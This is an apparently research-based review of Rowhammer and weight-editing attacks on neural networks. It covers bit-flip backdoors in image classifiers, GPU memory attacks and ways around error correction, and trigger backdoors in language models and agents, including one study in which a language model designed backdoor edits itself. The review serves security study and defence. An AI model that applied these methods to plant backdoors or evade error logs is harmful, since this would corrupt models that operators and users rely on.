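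The attack also worked on a real desktop. Using 16 vulnerable pages, it cut the median accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 95.9 to 9.3 per cent and that of a ResNet-50 from 96.1 to 21.6 per cent. In fewer than 3 per cent of runs on image models, some flips landed in unrelated data and crashed the program.

Reports that Rowhammer can reliably wreck neural networks are weak evidence that it can reliably plant backdoors, because a stray bit flip in an untargeted weight can spoil a backdoor but doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants to wreck the network.

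### Who is allowed to pause the victim?

Some processors have a built-in graphics processor that uses the computer's main memory, so memory faults can also affect models that run on it. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used ROBBIN's method to attack CIFAR-10 image classifiers running on the built-in graphics processor of an Intel Core i7-8700 with 8 gigabytes of DDR4. The accuracy and success columns are percentages.

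| Model | Pages the attacker had to place | Bit flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 18 | 70 | 90.5 | 82.8 | 89.7 |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 130 | 319 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 342 | 1,513 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 52 | 359 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 78 | 496 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 250 | 1,701 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

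The researchers report that every target page went to the intended place and every planned flip occurred. The average success rate was 88.9 per cent, but clean accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points, and by 11 for the 32-bit ResNet-50. They don't give the success rate of the trigger alone, which matters because the method comes from ROBBIN.

The attacker in this experiment is an ordinary program that can't modify the victim's application, but it can read the victim's model file, and it pauses the victim twice while the service is starting. It needs the pauses because the victim's next step came at most 296 microseconds after the attacker detected the right moment.

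On Linux, a program without special privileges can pause another only if both run under the same user account, so giving the model service its own account would stop the attack as demonstrated. An attacker who shares the victim's account usually does not need Rowhammer, because they can often overwrite the model file, or stop the service and start a copy with altered weights.

According to Abumandour and colleagues, *Don't Knock* and Groan also rely on access to the model file, because the attacker has to bring the victim's pages into chosen places in memory. Many systems let every user read shared files, but denying other accounts permission to read the model file would block this technique. Virtual machines also make it harder, since each normally loads its own copy of a file.

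Hiding the model file isn't a complete defence against Rowhammer, because account permissions can't stop the electrical effect itself. CoarseHammer doesn't need the file, because it predicts where the operating system will put the victim's weights as they load. However, its program has to run on the same processor core as the victim, and it only sabotages the model rather than adding a backdoor.

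### How many machines are vulnerable?

Laboratory results vary widely. The 2014 study found flips in 85 per cent of 129 modules, using special equipment that controlled the memory directly. Among later tests that used ordinary software, one found flips in 31 per cent of 42 DDR4 modules, and Blacksmith found them in all 40 modules tested. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger and more varied group of computers. The researchers handed out thousands of USB drives and put their software online so that volunteers could run seven automated Rowhammer tools on their own machines.

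Between December 2024 and June 2025, volunteers sent back results from 1,006 tests on 822 computers. The tools flipped bits in 126 of the tests (12.5 per cent) and on 93 of the computers (11.3 per cent).

This may understate how many machines are vulnerable. Most tools need to work out how the processor assigns addresses to physical memory before they can hammer effectively, and this step failed in 55 per cent of the tests. The tools also worked almost only on Intel processors, and the tests didn't include the tool designed for newer AMD machines and DDR5. Heckel and colleagues think better techniques could raise the share to between 20 and 40 per cent.

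In other ways the test favoured the attacker. Most of the DDR4 tools need very large blocks of memory, which the researchers' USB system set aside but an ordinary program usually can't get without higher privileges. The volunteers weren't a random sample. Most importantly, a computer counted as vulnerable if any bit flipped. Heckel and colleagues say that 10 to 20 per cent of machines is enough to interest real attackers, which is reasonable for attacks that can use many different flips. Far fewer machines would have a suitable weak cell for a particular model, few enough collateral flips, and a model service that the attacker can run code alongside.

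The physical tests in *Don't Knock*, ROBBIN, BridgeHammer and CoarseHammer cover little of this variety, because all four used Intel's Coffee Lake processors, which date from 2017. *ρHammer* (2025) shows how much the processor matters. On two more recent Intel generations, Alder Lake and Raptor Lake, older tools produced no flips, even with other memory modules, while the paper's new method produced 995 and 2,291 flips a minute. A machine may therefore resist current tools and still be vulnerable to later ones.

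### DDR5 and server memory

DDR5, the successor to DDR4, was supposed to be harder to attack. *Thunderhammer* (2025) notes that its standard refresh interval is 32 milliseconds, half that of DDR4. DDR5 chips also have built-in error correction. *TFL* (2026) reports that ZenHammer, the first successful attack on DDR5, worked on only one of ten modules.

A later attack called Phoenix produced reliable flips in DDR5 modules from SK Hynix. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that attacks on page tables worked every time, and that the researchers had a 73 per cent chance of stealing login keys from another virtual machine on the same server. They tested only SK Hynix modules, but told SecurityWeek that people shouldn't assume other DDR5 modules are safe. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix and slowed the system by 8.4 per cent.

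Phoenix makes a backdoor attack on DDR5 more plausible, but doesn't demonstrate one. The backdoor experiments described above used DDR3 or DDR4. Phoenix's attacks on page tables and login keys also didn't have to preserve a model's accuracy, which a backdoor must do.

The term "error correction" causes some confusion because it covers two different things. DDR5 chips correct some errors internally, but the researchers behind Phoenix told The Hacker News (2025) that this "does not stop RowHammer". Servers often use error-correcting memory (ECC), whose modules carry extra bits that let the processor check each word of data as it arrives. A DDR5 module can have internal correction without ECC, and *HammerSim* (2026), which presents a simulator for Rowhammer research, treats the two separately.

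ECC memory in servers typically corrects one wrong bit per word and reports an error when two are wrong. It would therefore repair OneFlip's single flip before the model used the weight. An attacker generally needs at least three flips in one word to get a change past the check, and those flips must produce data that the check classifies as valid or correctable.

That makes placement much harder. With 64-bit words and the median rate of 33 flippable bits per million, and again assuming independence, 1 GiB of memory would have about a one-in-five chance of containing even one word with three weak cells. The chance that it contains such a word with one of those cells at a chosen position within a page is about 0.00002. Clustering of weak cells would improve these chances, perhaps greatly. But the extra flips would also change the intended weight or its neighbours, since a 64-bit word holds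 only eight 8-bit weights or two 32-bit ones.

Researchers have nevertheless beaten ECC in other kinds of attack. Heckel and colleagues cite a 2019 study that did so, and *PVAC* (2026) cites *ECC.fail* (2025), which describes Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory. But none of the backdoor papers above reports beating ECC.

ECC also makes the attacker's preparation easier to detect. While the attacker searches for usable combinations of weak cells, the memory corrects and detects errors, and *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* points out that Linux logs them with their type and address. An operator who watches those logs could notice the search before the attacker has changed any weights.

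## Are the graphics processors that run AI models exposed?

Most of the attacks in the previous section flip bits in main memory, but a separate graphics card reads the model's weights from its own memory chips. If a bit in main memory flips after the program has copied the weights to the card, the model's answers stay the same until the program loads the weights again. A flip before the copy would carry over to the card, but the attacker would have to cause it before or during start-up. This problem didn't affect BridgeHammer because its target, a built-in graphics processor, used main memory.

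An attacker who wants to alter a model already on a card has to flip bits in the card's own memory. Workstation cards such as Nvidia's RTX A6000 use GDDR6 memory. Most data-centre accelerators, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor. Researchers have reported Rowhammer bit flips on several GDDR6 cards, but not on any Nvidia card with HBM.

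### Five attacks on workstation cards

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) described the first Rowhammer attack on a separate Nvidia graphics card, an A6000. Graphics memory is harder to hammer than main memory because each access takes longer and there is less time to disturb a row before it is refreshed (32 milliseconds or less, according to *GPUHammer*). Nvidia also doesn't publish how its cards arrange data in memory or how they protect it. The researchers compensated for the slow accesses by running many at once, using an ordinary program without administrator rights.

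The researchers found about two bit flips in each bank, a 128-megabyte block of the card's memory. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that just one flip cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent.

Three more attacks followed in April 2026. All three corrupt the card's page tables instead of the weights. These tables record where each program's data is. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer (University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech) and GeForge (Wan, Guo and colleagues), let an ordinary program access the computer's main memory and take control of the machine, but only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a graphics card can reach.

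*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) took control of a machine with the IOMMU on by also exploiting flaws in Nvidia's driver.

Reports differ on how many bit flips these attacks cause. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129 per bank for GDDRHammer, while a later paper from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer gives 94.8. For GeForge, Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) lists totals of 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and 202 on an A6000.

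These differences are small compared with the results of *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which in August 2026 reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which divert the memory's built-in protection, while GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to its target.

The table uses the flip counts that Lin, Qu and colleagues compiled, all with error correction off.

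| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte, A6000 | Destroyed a model's accuracy | Took control of the machine | Installed a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Yes | No | No |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 758 | Not reported | Yes, with the IOMMU off | Not reported |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | Not reported | Yes, with the IOMMU off | Not reported |
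| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Yes, by altering code | Yes, even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Not tested | Yes, even with error correction on | No |

GPUThor's rates work out to 8 to 44 flips per million bits, compared with 33 for the median DDR4 module in the previous section. The most vulnerable of these graphics cards are now about as easy to hammer as ordinary main memory.

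It still isn't easy to flip one chosen bit of a model. Nvidia's driver normally allocates memory in pages of two megabytes, which have about 16.8 million bit positions. Lin, Qu and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 for four days and found 57,247 flips. If those flips are spread evenly, the chance that one of them matches a chosen position in the page is about 0.3 per cent. An attacker using a method like OneFlip, which had 789 candidate bits in one model, could expect two or three matches, though some would flip in the wrong direction. The attacker would also have to get the victim's weights onto the matching page. None of the three Toronto papers reports an attempt to plant a backdoor this way.

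### Control of the card makes precise flips unnecessary

An attacker can avoid the placement problem by first corrupting a page table, which many different flips can do. Lin, Yan and colleagues found 34 flips in six banks, and nine were usable. Finding each usable flip took about three hours. After that, their program gained access to all the memory on the card in under 20 seconds. With error correction off, GPUThor completed the whole process in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on each of its four cards.

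A program with this access can read other programs' weights as well as change them. Lin, Yan and colleagues copied weights from a running language-model server, which gave them the knowledge a white-box attacker needs. The attacker could then work out a backdoor on another computer and write the new values directly into the card's memory, much as Costales and colleagues did in main memory. This attack would not depend on which memory cells are faulty, and it would not accidentally flip other bits in the weights.

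The researchers didn't install a backdoor, so this is an inference, but it is fairly safe because software experiments have shown that models with suitably edited weights respond to triggers. The attacker would still have to find the right weights in the card's memory.

Lin, Yan and colleagues sabotaged models by changing one instruction in a running copy of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Running times changed by less than 7 per cent. Choosing an instruction at random didn't work, even after 1,000 attempts, but a systematic search found a suitable one in under two hours. The weights stayed the same, so an integrity check on them would not have detected the attack.

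The objection that an attacker must already have compromised the system applies once they control the whole machine. It applies less if they control only the graphics card's memory and can't yet replace the victim's software on the host computer.

### What does error correction do?

Workstation cards have optional ECC, which has the same limits as the ECC in servers. Nvidia doesn't publish the details, but Lin, Qu and colleagues inferred from their tests that the card stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. When the card corrects a single flipped bit in a block, it adds one to an error counter and keeps running.

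If two bits in the block flip, the card stops every program running on it and needs a reset. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place. The card then "corrects" a fourth bit, and programs go on using the corrupted data.

Before GPUThor, ECC stopped the known attacks on these cards, because the bits they flipped were too sparse for two to fall in one block. But ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with ECC off by default, and the provider that Lin, Qu and colleagues used gave customers no way to turn it on.

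### GPUThor with ECC on

Only the A6000 belonged to the researchers, so it was the only card they could test with ECC on. In four banks, the attack caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one triple error that escaped detection. (TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* instead gives 387 double and two triple errors with ECC on. Those are the researchers' counts from all four cards with ECC off.)

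The attack is easy to notice if the attacker hammers continuously, because this caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error forced a reset. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives the rate as one every two hours, but the paper's figure is 23.5 per bank in a day of hammering. Lin, Qu and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine that takes 0.3 hours to recover from each error would be out of service for 22.7 per cent of the day.

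The card also replaces each row that has an uncorrectable error with a spare. Each bank has eight spares. The ninth error, which came within 18 hours, set a warning flag that qualifies the card for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy.

An attacker with more time can avoid most of these signs. The researchers found a way to locate each flip separately without causing an uncorrectable error, although it took about four days. The final stage then took less than two minutes. Twenty-six of the 94 double errors could be used to take control, as could the triple error.

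Double errors are useful to an attacker because the card's programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the error, and the attack needed less than 1 millisecond. This method worked only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default on Ubuntu Linux. The triple error doesn't stop the card at all, and the attack that used it worked with the IOMMU on. ECC therefore lengthened the attack from about a minute to several days but didn't prevent it.

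ECC remains a serious obstacle to planting a backdoor directly in the weights. A double error stops the victim's program, and the altered weights are lost when the service restarts from a clean file. A triple error leaves the program running, but the researchers found only one in four banks, and it changes four bits in the same 16 bytes. An attacker would do better to use the error to take over the host computer. The attacker would keep that control after the card crashes, and could alter the model's file before the service reloads it.

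Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors or replaced rows. This should catch a careless attacker, but triple errors don't cause the card to replace a row, and the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand.

### Are data-centre accelerators vulnerable too?

Lin, Qu and colleagues tested only one HBM card, Nvidia's A30, which has HBM2. They ran GPUThor at every intensity on one gigabyte of its memory and got no bit flips. They also got none on the data-centre cards A10, L4 and L40, on a laptop RTX 3080, on the RTX 4090, or on workstation cards from Ada, the generation after Ampere. The A10 and the laptop card use the same processor designs as some of the vulnerable cards, so the difference probably lies in the memory or its protection.

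A failed attack doesn't prove that a card is safe. The researchers designed GPUThor around the protection they observed in Ampere workstation cards, and other memory might need a different approach. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues studied Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in 2023, and Lin, Qu and colleagues cite that study as showing a protection similar to the one in GDDR6. But testing one gigabyte of one older card provides very little evidence either way about the accelerators that run large models now.

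Nvidia said that cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM2, showed no bit flips, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. On the GPUHammer website, researchers answer "Currently, no" when asked whether the H100, with HBM3, or the RTX 5090, with GDDR7, is affected, but that answer predates GPUThor. HBM3 and GDDR7 both support error correction inside the memory chips. Similar correction in DDR5 didn't stop the Phoenix attack, but nobody has shown an equivalent attack on HBM3 or GDDR7.

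Some claims go beyond what has been tested. TecnoAndroid describes GPUThor as feasible on the A100. The paper argues that triple errors would get past the A100's ECC, but the researchers didn't test that card. Nvidia's 2025 security notice suggests that four generations of cards, up to Blackwell, may be affected, but this is a precaution rather than a measurement. Lin, Yan and colleagues tested their takeover of the host computer on an L4, but they had to simulate the bit flips.

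The A100 and later server cards also handle uncorrectable errors better. They can stop just the program that hit the error and take the faulty memory page out of use, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other users' programs.

### Do cloud customers share a card?

An attacker can reach another person's model through card memory only by running a program on the same card. Nvidia's software lets programs share a card in two main ways. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the processor, and their data can stay in the card's memory between turns. With the Multi-Process Service, they run at the same time. GPUBreach works with both.

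Lin, Yan and colleagues cite documentation from Google and Alibaba on sharing a card among containers, which are isolated packages of software on one machine. The documentation shows that the technology is available, but neither GPUBreach nor GPUThor measures how often cloud companies put unrelated customers on the same card. A company might share a card only among its own employees or services. In that case, the attacker would have to be an insider or someone who has already broken into one of the containers.

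Many customers rent a whole card instead of sharing one. The card's memory then holds no other customer's weights, so attacking it can't change anyone else's model. Taking control of the operating system may not help the attacker much either, because customers often already have administrator rights on the virtual machine they rent. To reach other customers, the attacker would have to break out of the virtual machine, which these papers don't demonstrate.

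Multi-Instance GPU, a feature of some server cards, gives each user a separate part of the processor and memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues list its effect on their attack as "unknown". Some virtual graphics cards disable a memory feature that GPUBreach needs, which blocks the attack in its current form.

Customers of a hosted model service usually can't run programs on the provider's cards, and none of the five attacks works through the inputs they send.

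### How have Nvidia and cloud providers responded?

In 2025, Nvidia advised its customers to turn on ECC. After GPUBreach, OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, also told its members to avoid sharing cards between tenants and to keep drivers up to date. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 bounty, and Nvidia told them it might update its notice.

Lin, Qu and colleagues reported GPUThor to Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August. According to TecnoAndroid, it recommends combining ECC with isolation. An OSG (2026) alert four days later noted that GPUThor had no CVE, the standard catalogue number for a software or hardware vulnerability. TechRadar found no patch in September. A software update can't repair the memory cells, but it could make the page tables harder to attack or stop the driver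 from accepting corrupted data.

Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, his report on GDDRHammer, that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research. The GPUThor researchers plan to release their code on 15 November 2026, which will let others test more cards but also make the attack easier to copy.

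## Does it carry over to large language models?

Almost all the backdoors described so far are in image classifiers, which process a picture once and pick one answer from a fixed list. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, picks one, and adds it to the input for the next step. An attacker who raises the score of one token therefore controls only one token of the answer. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) points out that earlier editing attacks mostly determine the opening words, after which the model can return to its usual behaviour.

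Triggers are harder to design too. OneFlip computes a pattern of pixels that strongly activates one neuron, but a text trigger must be made of whole tokens, and often someone other than the attacker types them. To see how much this matters, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted Targeted Bit Trojan to six language models in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*. With 50 bit flips allowed and ordinary product words such as "sneakers" as triggers, the attack succeeded between 0 and 55.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

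Language models also usually run on graphics processors. Larger models are split across several, so the weights an attacker wants to change may be on different processors.

### Editing a stored association

Most backdoors in language models' weights come from weight editing, which changes many weights slightly instead of flipping a few bits. Nearly all large language models are transformers. These alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Researchers who edit models treat a feed-forward layer as a store of associations. The key $k$, a list of numbers, represents a context such as "the CEO of Apple". Multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix $W$ gives a value, $v = Wk$, which makes the model more likely to answer "Tim Cook".

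To make the same key produce a different value $v^*$, an editor can add a correction to the matrix. In its simplest form:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

The bracket is the gap between the output the editor wants and the current one. $k^\top$ is the key written as a row, and $k^\top k$ is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts by

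$$(v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top k'}{k^\top k}$$

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If they don't overlap at all, the edit has no effect on $k'$. A rare or invented word therefore makes a good trigger, because few ordinary sentences should produce a similar key. Practical methods such as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022) also use statistics from ordinary text to limit the edit's effect on the keys the model uses most.

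The correction is called low-rank because it is built from very few rows and columns of numbers, in this case one of each. Multiplying them together gives a correction that changes nearly every weight in the matrix. One such matrix in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, has 6,400 × 1,600 weights, or about 10.2 million. An attack that edits three such matrices changes about 31 million weights, or 2 per cent of the model. Making those changes through memory faults would probably take well over 100 million exact bit flips, while OneFlip needs one. Weight editing is therefore a method for someone who can write to the model through software.

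### BadEdit and PoisonGPT

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this editing technique into a backdoor attack in *BadEdit*. A trigger word has a different key in every sentence, so they averaged its key over several contexts and used 15 example sentences instead of one. They also made a second correction, using the same sentences without the trigger, to preserve normal answers. The attacker downloads a public model, edits it, uploads it as a good general model, and later puts the trigger in a prompt.

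The tests used GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, which has six billion weights, with the meaningless word "tq" as the trigger. The edits took two minutes for GPT-2-XL and just over six minutes for GPT-J. The table shows attack success in per cent, before and after further training on clean data. This was training on the task itself for the first two tasks, and general training to follow instructions for the other two.

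| Task and attacker's target | GPT-2-XL, edited | GPT-2-XL, after further training | GPT-J, edited | GPT-J, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews: "Negative" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.34 |
| Sorting news stories: "Sports" | 99.95 | 99.91 | 100 | 85.13 |
| Naming a person's mother tongue: "Hungarian" | 99.84 | 99.92 | 99.97 | 99.85 |
| Writing about a topic: negative tone | 96.40 | 82.50 | 96.92 | 84.39 |

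The trigger had almost no effect on the unmodified models, producing the target less than 0.1 per cent of the time on the first three tasks and 5 to 7 per cent of the time on the last. Side effects were small. GPT-2-XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 44.3 per cent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on 15 poisoned examples cut it by about a quarter.

The first three tasks end in a short, fixed answer, which is close to what a classifier does. Only the fourth tests longer text, and further training weakened GPT-2-XL's backdoor most on that task. The original models also weren't very good at some of these tasks. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2-XL judged only 57.8 per cent of film reviews correctly, not much better than chance, so keeping that accuracy after the edit is a weak test. With examples, it scored 86.12 per cent before the edit and 86.08 per cent after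 it.

PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, is often mentioned alongside BadEdit, but it changed a single fact. Mithril used ROME to make GPT-J output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a misspelled version of its developer's name. An edit like this needs only one statement of the false fact. Mithril reported that the edited model's score on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

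PoisonGPT has no trigger, so anyone who asks about the Moon landing gets the false answer, and people who know the right one could report it. With BadEdit, users would see the wrong answer only if their prompt contained a trigger word they have no reason to type. A planted falsehood suits an attacker who wants to mislead the public. An attacker who wants to control particular answers would do better with a backdoor, provided they can get the trigger into the prompt.

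Either kind of edit can also be made after the model has loaded. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) built a malicious software library that planted a false answer about the Moon landing in a small transformer by rewriting its weights in graphics memory, leaving the model's file unchanged. Their employer, Stealthium, sells software to detect such changes. The attacker's code was already running inside the victim's program, so the earlier objection about prior compromise applies in full.

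### Editing newer models

GPT-2-XL and GPT-J are now very old. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent open-weight models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They had another language model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, design the edits and choose where to make them. They gave it a description of the backdoor, several hundred labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting and changing the weights. The backdoor was meant to make the target model call a positive review negative whenever a special symbol appeared just before its answer.

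All 18 attempts worked, at an average cost of $1.74 and in an average of 16.5 minutes. In the edited models, adding the symbol flipped the rating of 99.2 per cent of positive reviews of the kind used for editing and 97.6 per cent of those from a different source. In the original models, it flipped at most 5.1 per cent. Accuracy on reviews without the symbol hardly changed. The smallest edit altered 6,144 weights in Llama-3.2-1B, or 0.0005 per cent of the model. BadEdit changed about 5,000 times as many in GPT-2-XL, but 6,144 is still thousands more than anyone could realistically change through chosen memory faults.

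The editing model chose the last block of layers in 17 of the 18 runs, while BadEdit did notably worse when it edited the last five layers. The position of the trigger probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues put the trigger symbol immediately before the answer, where the last layer can act on it directly. BadEdit puts its trigger anywhere in the prompt, so later attention layers have to carry the effect to where the answer begins.

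This makes their backdoor easier to build but harder to use. The symbol has to come after the word "Sentiment:", which is part of the operator's fixed prompt, so someone who could only submit a review couldn't put it there. The edited models were designed to ignore the symbol inside a review. The attack also controls just one word of output, and the models are small. The researchers included mathematics problems and instructions that need longer answers only to check for side effects. None of the five test suites they ran on every edited model involved later fine-tuning, so BadEdit remains the better evidence on the effect of fine-tuning.

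*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) sets a harder test. The editing model gets the weights and a description of the backdoor, but no examples, and it can't run the target model to check its work. The study covers three target architectures and compares five editing models. The backdoored model again outputs a class rather than text. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that weight editing no longer takes much expertise, though the attacker still has to get the edited model to a victim.

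### What have bit flips done to language models?

Most bit-flip attacks on language models are meant to make them useless, which takes very few flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack in which three flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from 67.3 per cent to zero, and *SBFA* (2025) describes one that needs a single flip. Galil and colleagues cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78 per cent to zero with two flips. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the two flips were in different experts.

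Some attacks do less obvious damage. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) chooses bit flips that make a model's answers wrong but keep its sentences fluent. *BitHydra* (2025) reports that one to four flips made over 90 per cent of prompts produce answers of the maximum length, which wastes the operator's computing time. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) is one of several studies in which bit flips weaken a model's safety behaviour in general.

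None of these attacks uses a trigger. *TFL* comes closer to a backdoor, because its flips change the answers to two chosen questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain. It needed 3 or 4 flips for Qwen3-8B, 7 for a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the largest model wasn't the hardest to change. The choice of false answer mattered more than the model's size. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, a real president, took one flip, but making it name "Sakiko" took eight. Like PoisonGPT, the altered model gives its false answers to everyone who asks.

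*TFL* claims little or no damage to other answers, but its own comparison makes that doubtful. The 8-bit Llama model scored 36 per cent on a trivia test after the attack. The same table lists 61 per cent for a Llama model altered by another method with 50 flips, so the unmodified model presumably scored at least that much. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model also scored about 20 points lower after *TFL*'s attack than after the other method. The test conditions may have differed slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain such large gaps.

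Flip-Agent, an attack by Wang, Wu and colleagues, does use triggers. It targets agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and use outside tools. In a shopping task, the word "sneakers" in a user's request might make the agent recommend Adidas. The attack flips up to 50 bits in an 8-bit model, favouring flips that increase the model's attention to the trigger. The trigger can also appear in text the agent receives partway through the task, such as a list of products, or it can change which tool the agent uses. The table shows success rates in per cent for the four models the team tested in all three ways.

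| Model | Trigger in the user's request | Trigger in text received during the task | Choice of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1 | 50.0 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 61.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 38.9 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6 | 22.2 | 82.1 |

The figures in the second column are much lower because far more text surrounds the trigger. For Llama-3.1-8B, the input partway through a task can be over seven times as long as the user's request. The lower figures are a serious limitation, since the text an agent reads during a task, such as a web page, is where an outsider could most easily plant a trigger. However, one model not in the table, AgentLM-7B, still reached 94.4 per cent in that column's setting.

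When the trigger was in the user's request, 90 to 100 per cent of the agents' answers to other requests stayed the same. Nearly all of those figures are exact multiples of 5, which suggests there were few test requests. Wang, Wu and colleagues also don't say how often the unmodified agents already recommended the chosen brand. This is the trigger-only rate, which is so important for image classifiers.

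### Has anyone done this with real memory faults?

As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have installed a triggered backdoor in a language model through physical memory faults. Flip-Agent comes closest in behaviour, but its paper reports no test on faulty memory. BridgeHammer installs backdoors through real faults, but it was tested only on image classifiers, as were the earlier physical attacks that Wang, Roy and Fei review.

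*TFL* describes a Rowhammer test machine with about 5.5 million flippable bits, but gives no separate success rate for models altered on that machine. The machine had two 4-gigabyte memory modules, too little to hold all of Qwen3-8B, which takes up about 16 gigabytes in its 16-bit form. The researchers may have flipped bits in only part of the model. That would show that the faults are possible, but not that the attack works on a running service.

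Physical faults have damaged language models. Abumandour and colleagues, for example, used them to reduce four models to chance accuracy. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes an attack on models running on a graphics processor. It flips one bit in main memory, in the code that directs the processor's work. Depending on the bit, the model produced gibberish or took 97 to 125 times as long to answer. The attack doesn't need to reach the weights, which are on a separate card, but it doesn't give the attacker control over what the model says.

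Finding suitable memory cells for all 50 of Flip-Agent's flips is plausible. On the median DDR4 module from the earlier calculation, with 1 GiB mapped, the chance is between 50 and 99 per cent, depending on how much the direction of the flips reduces the odds. This assumes that every bit is in a different page and ignores collateral flips. However, the model would have to run from main memory. The researchers ran their experiments on Nvidia A100 cards, on which nobody has reported Rowhammer flips.

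### Open models and hosted ones

All of these targeted attacks need the model's weights, so they suit open-weight models. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes searching an offline copy of the model, as attackers do with image classifiers. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) assumes the victim has downloaded an open model and runs it on a shared cloud machine or a small device.

The victim's model doesn't always have to be identical to the one the attacker studied. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) chose bit positions on language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in models that were built on those language models and also process images. Accuracy fell by at least half in every case tested. A backdoor is less likely than this kind of damage to carry over to a modified model, because it depends on the model's exact response to one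 trigger.

An attacker targeting a closed hosted model has no weights to search and little chance of write access. They would first have to steal the weights or work with an insider, and an insider with write access would not need to cause memory faults.

### Copies, formats and split models

Large services also run many copies of a model at once, and a memory fault changes only one of them. If a service spreads requests evenly over 20 copies and the attacker has altered one, a backdoor that works 95 per cent of the time on that copy works on fewer than 5 per cent of triggered requests overall. The attacker could repeat a request until it reached the altered copy, but could not rely on someone else's request reaching it. An edit to the shared file would reach all 20 copies the next time they load it, unless a signature check rejects the file.

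The copies may not be in the same format either. Operators often convert a 16-bit model to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, sometimes as it loads. A list of bits to flip in the 16-bit version is useless for the 8-bit one, because the same weight is stored as different bits. An edit to the original file could survive the conversion, but rounding might erase part of an edit made of millions of tiny changes. If the attacker knows which conversion the victim uses, they can test this on an open model by converting their own copy the same way.

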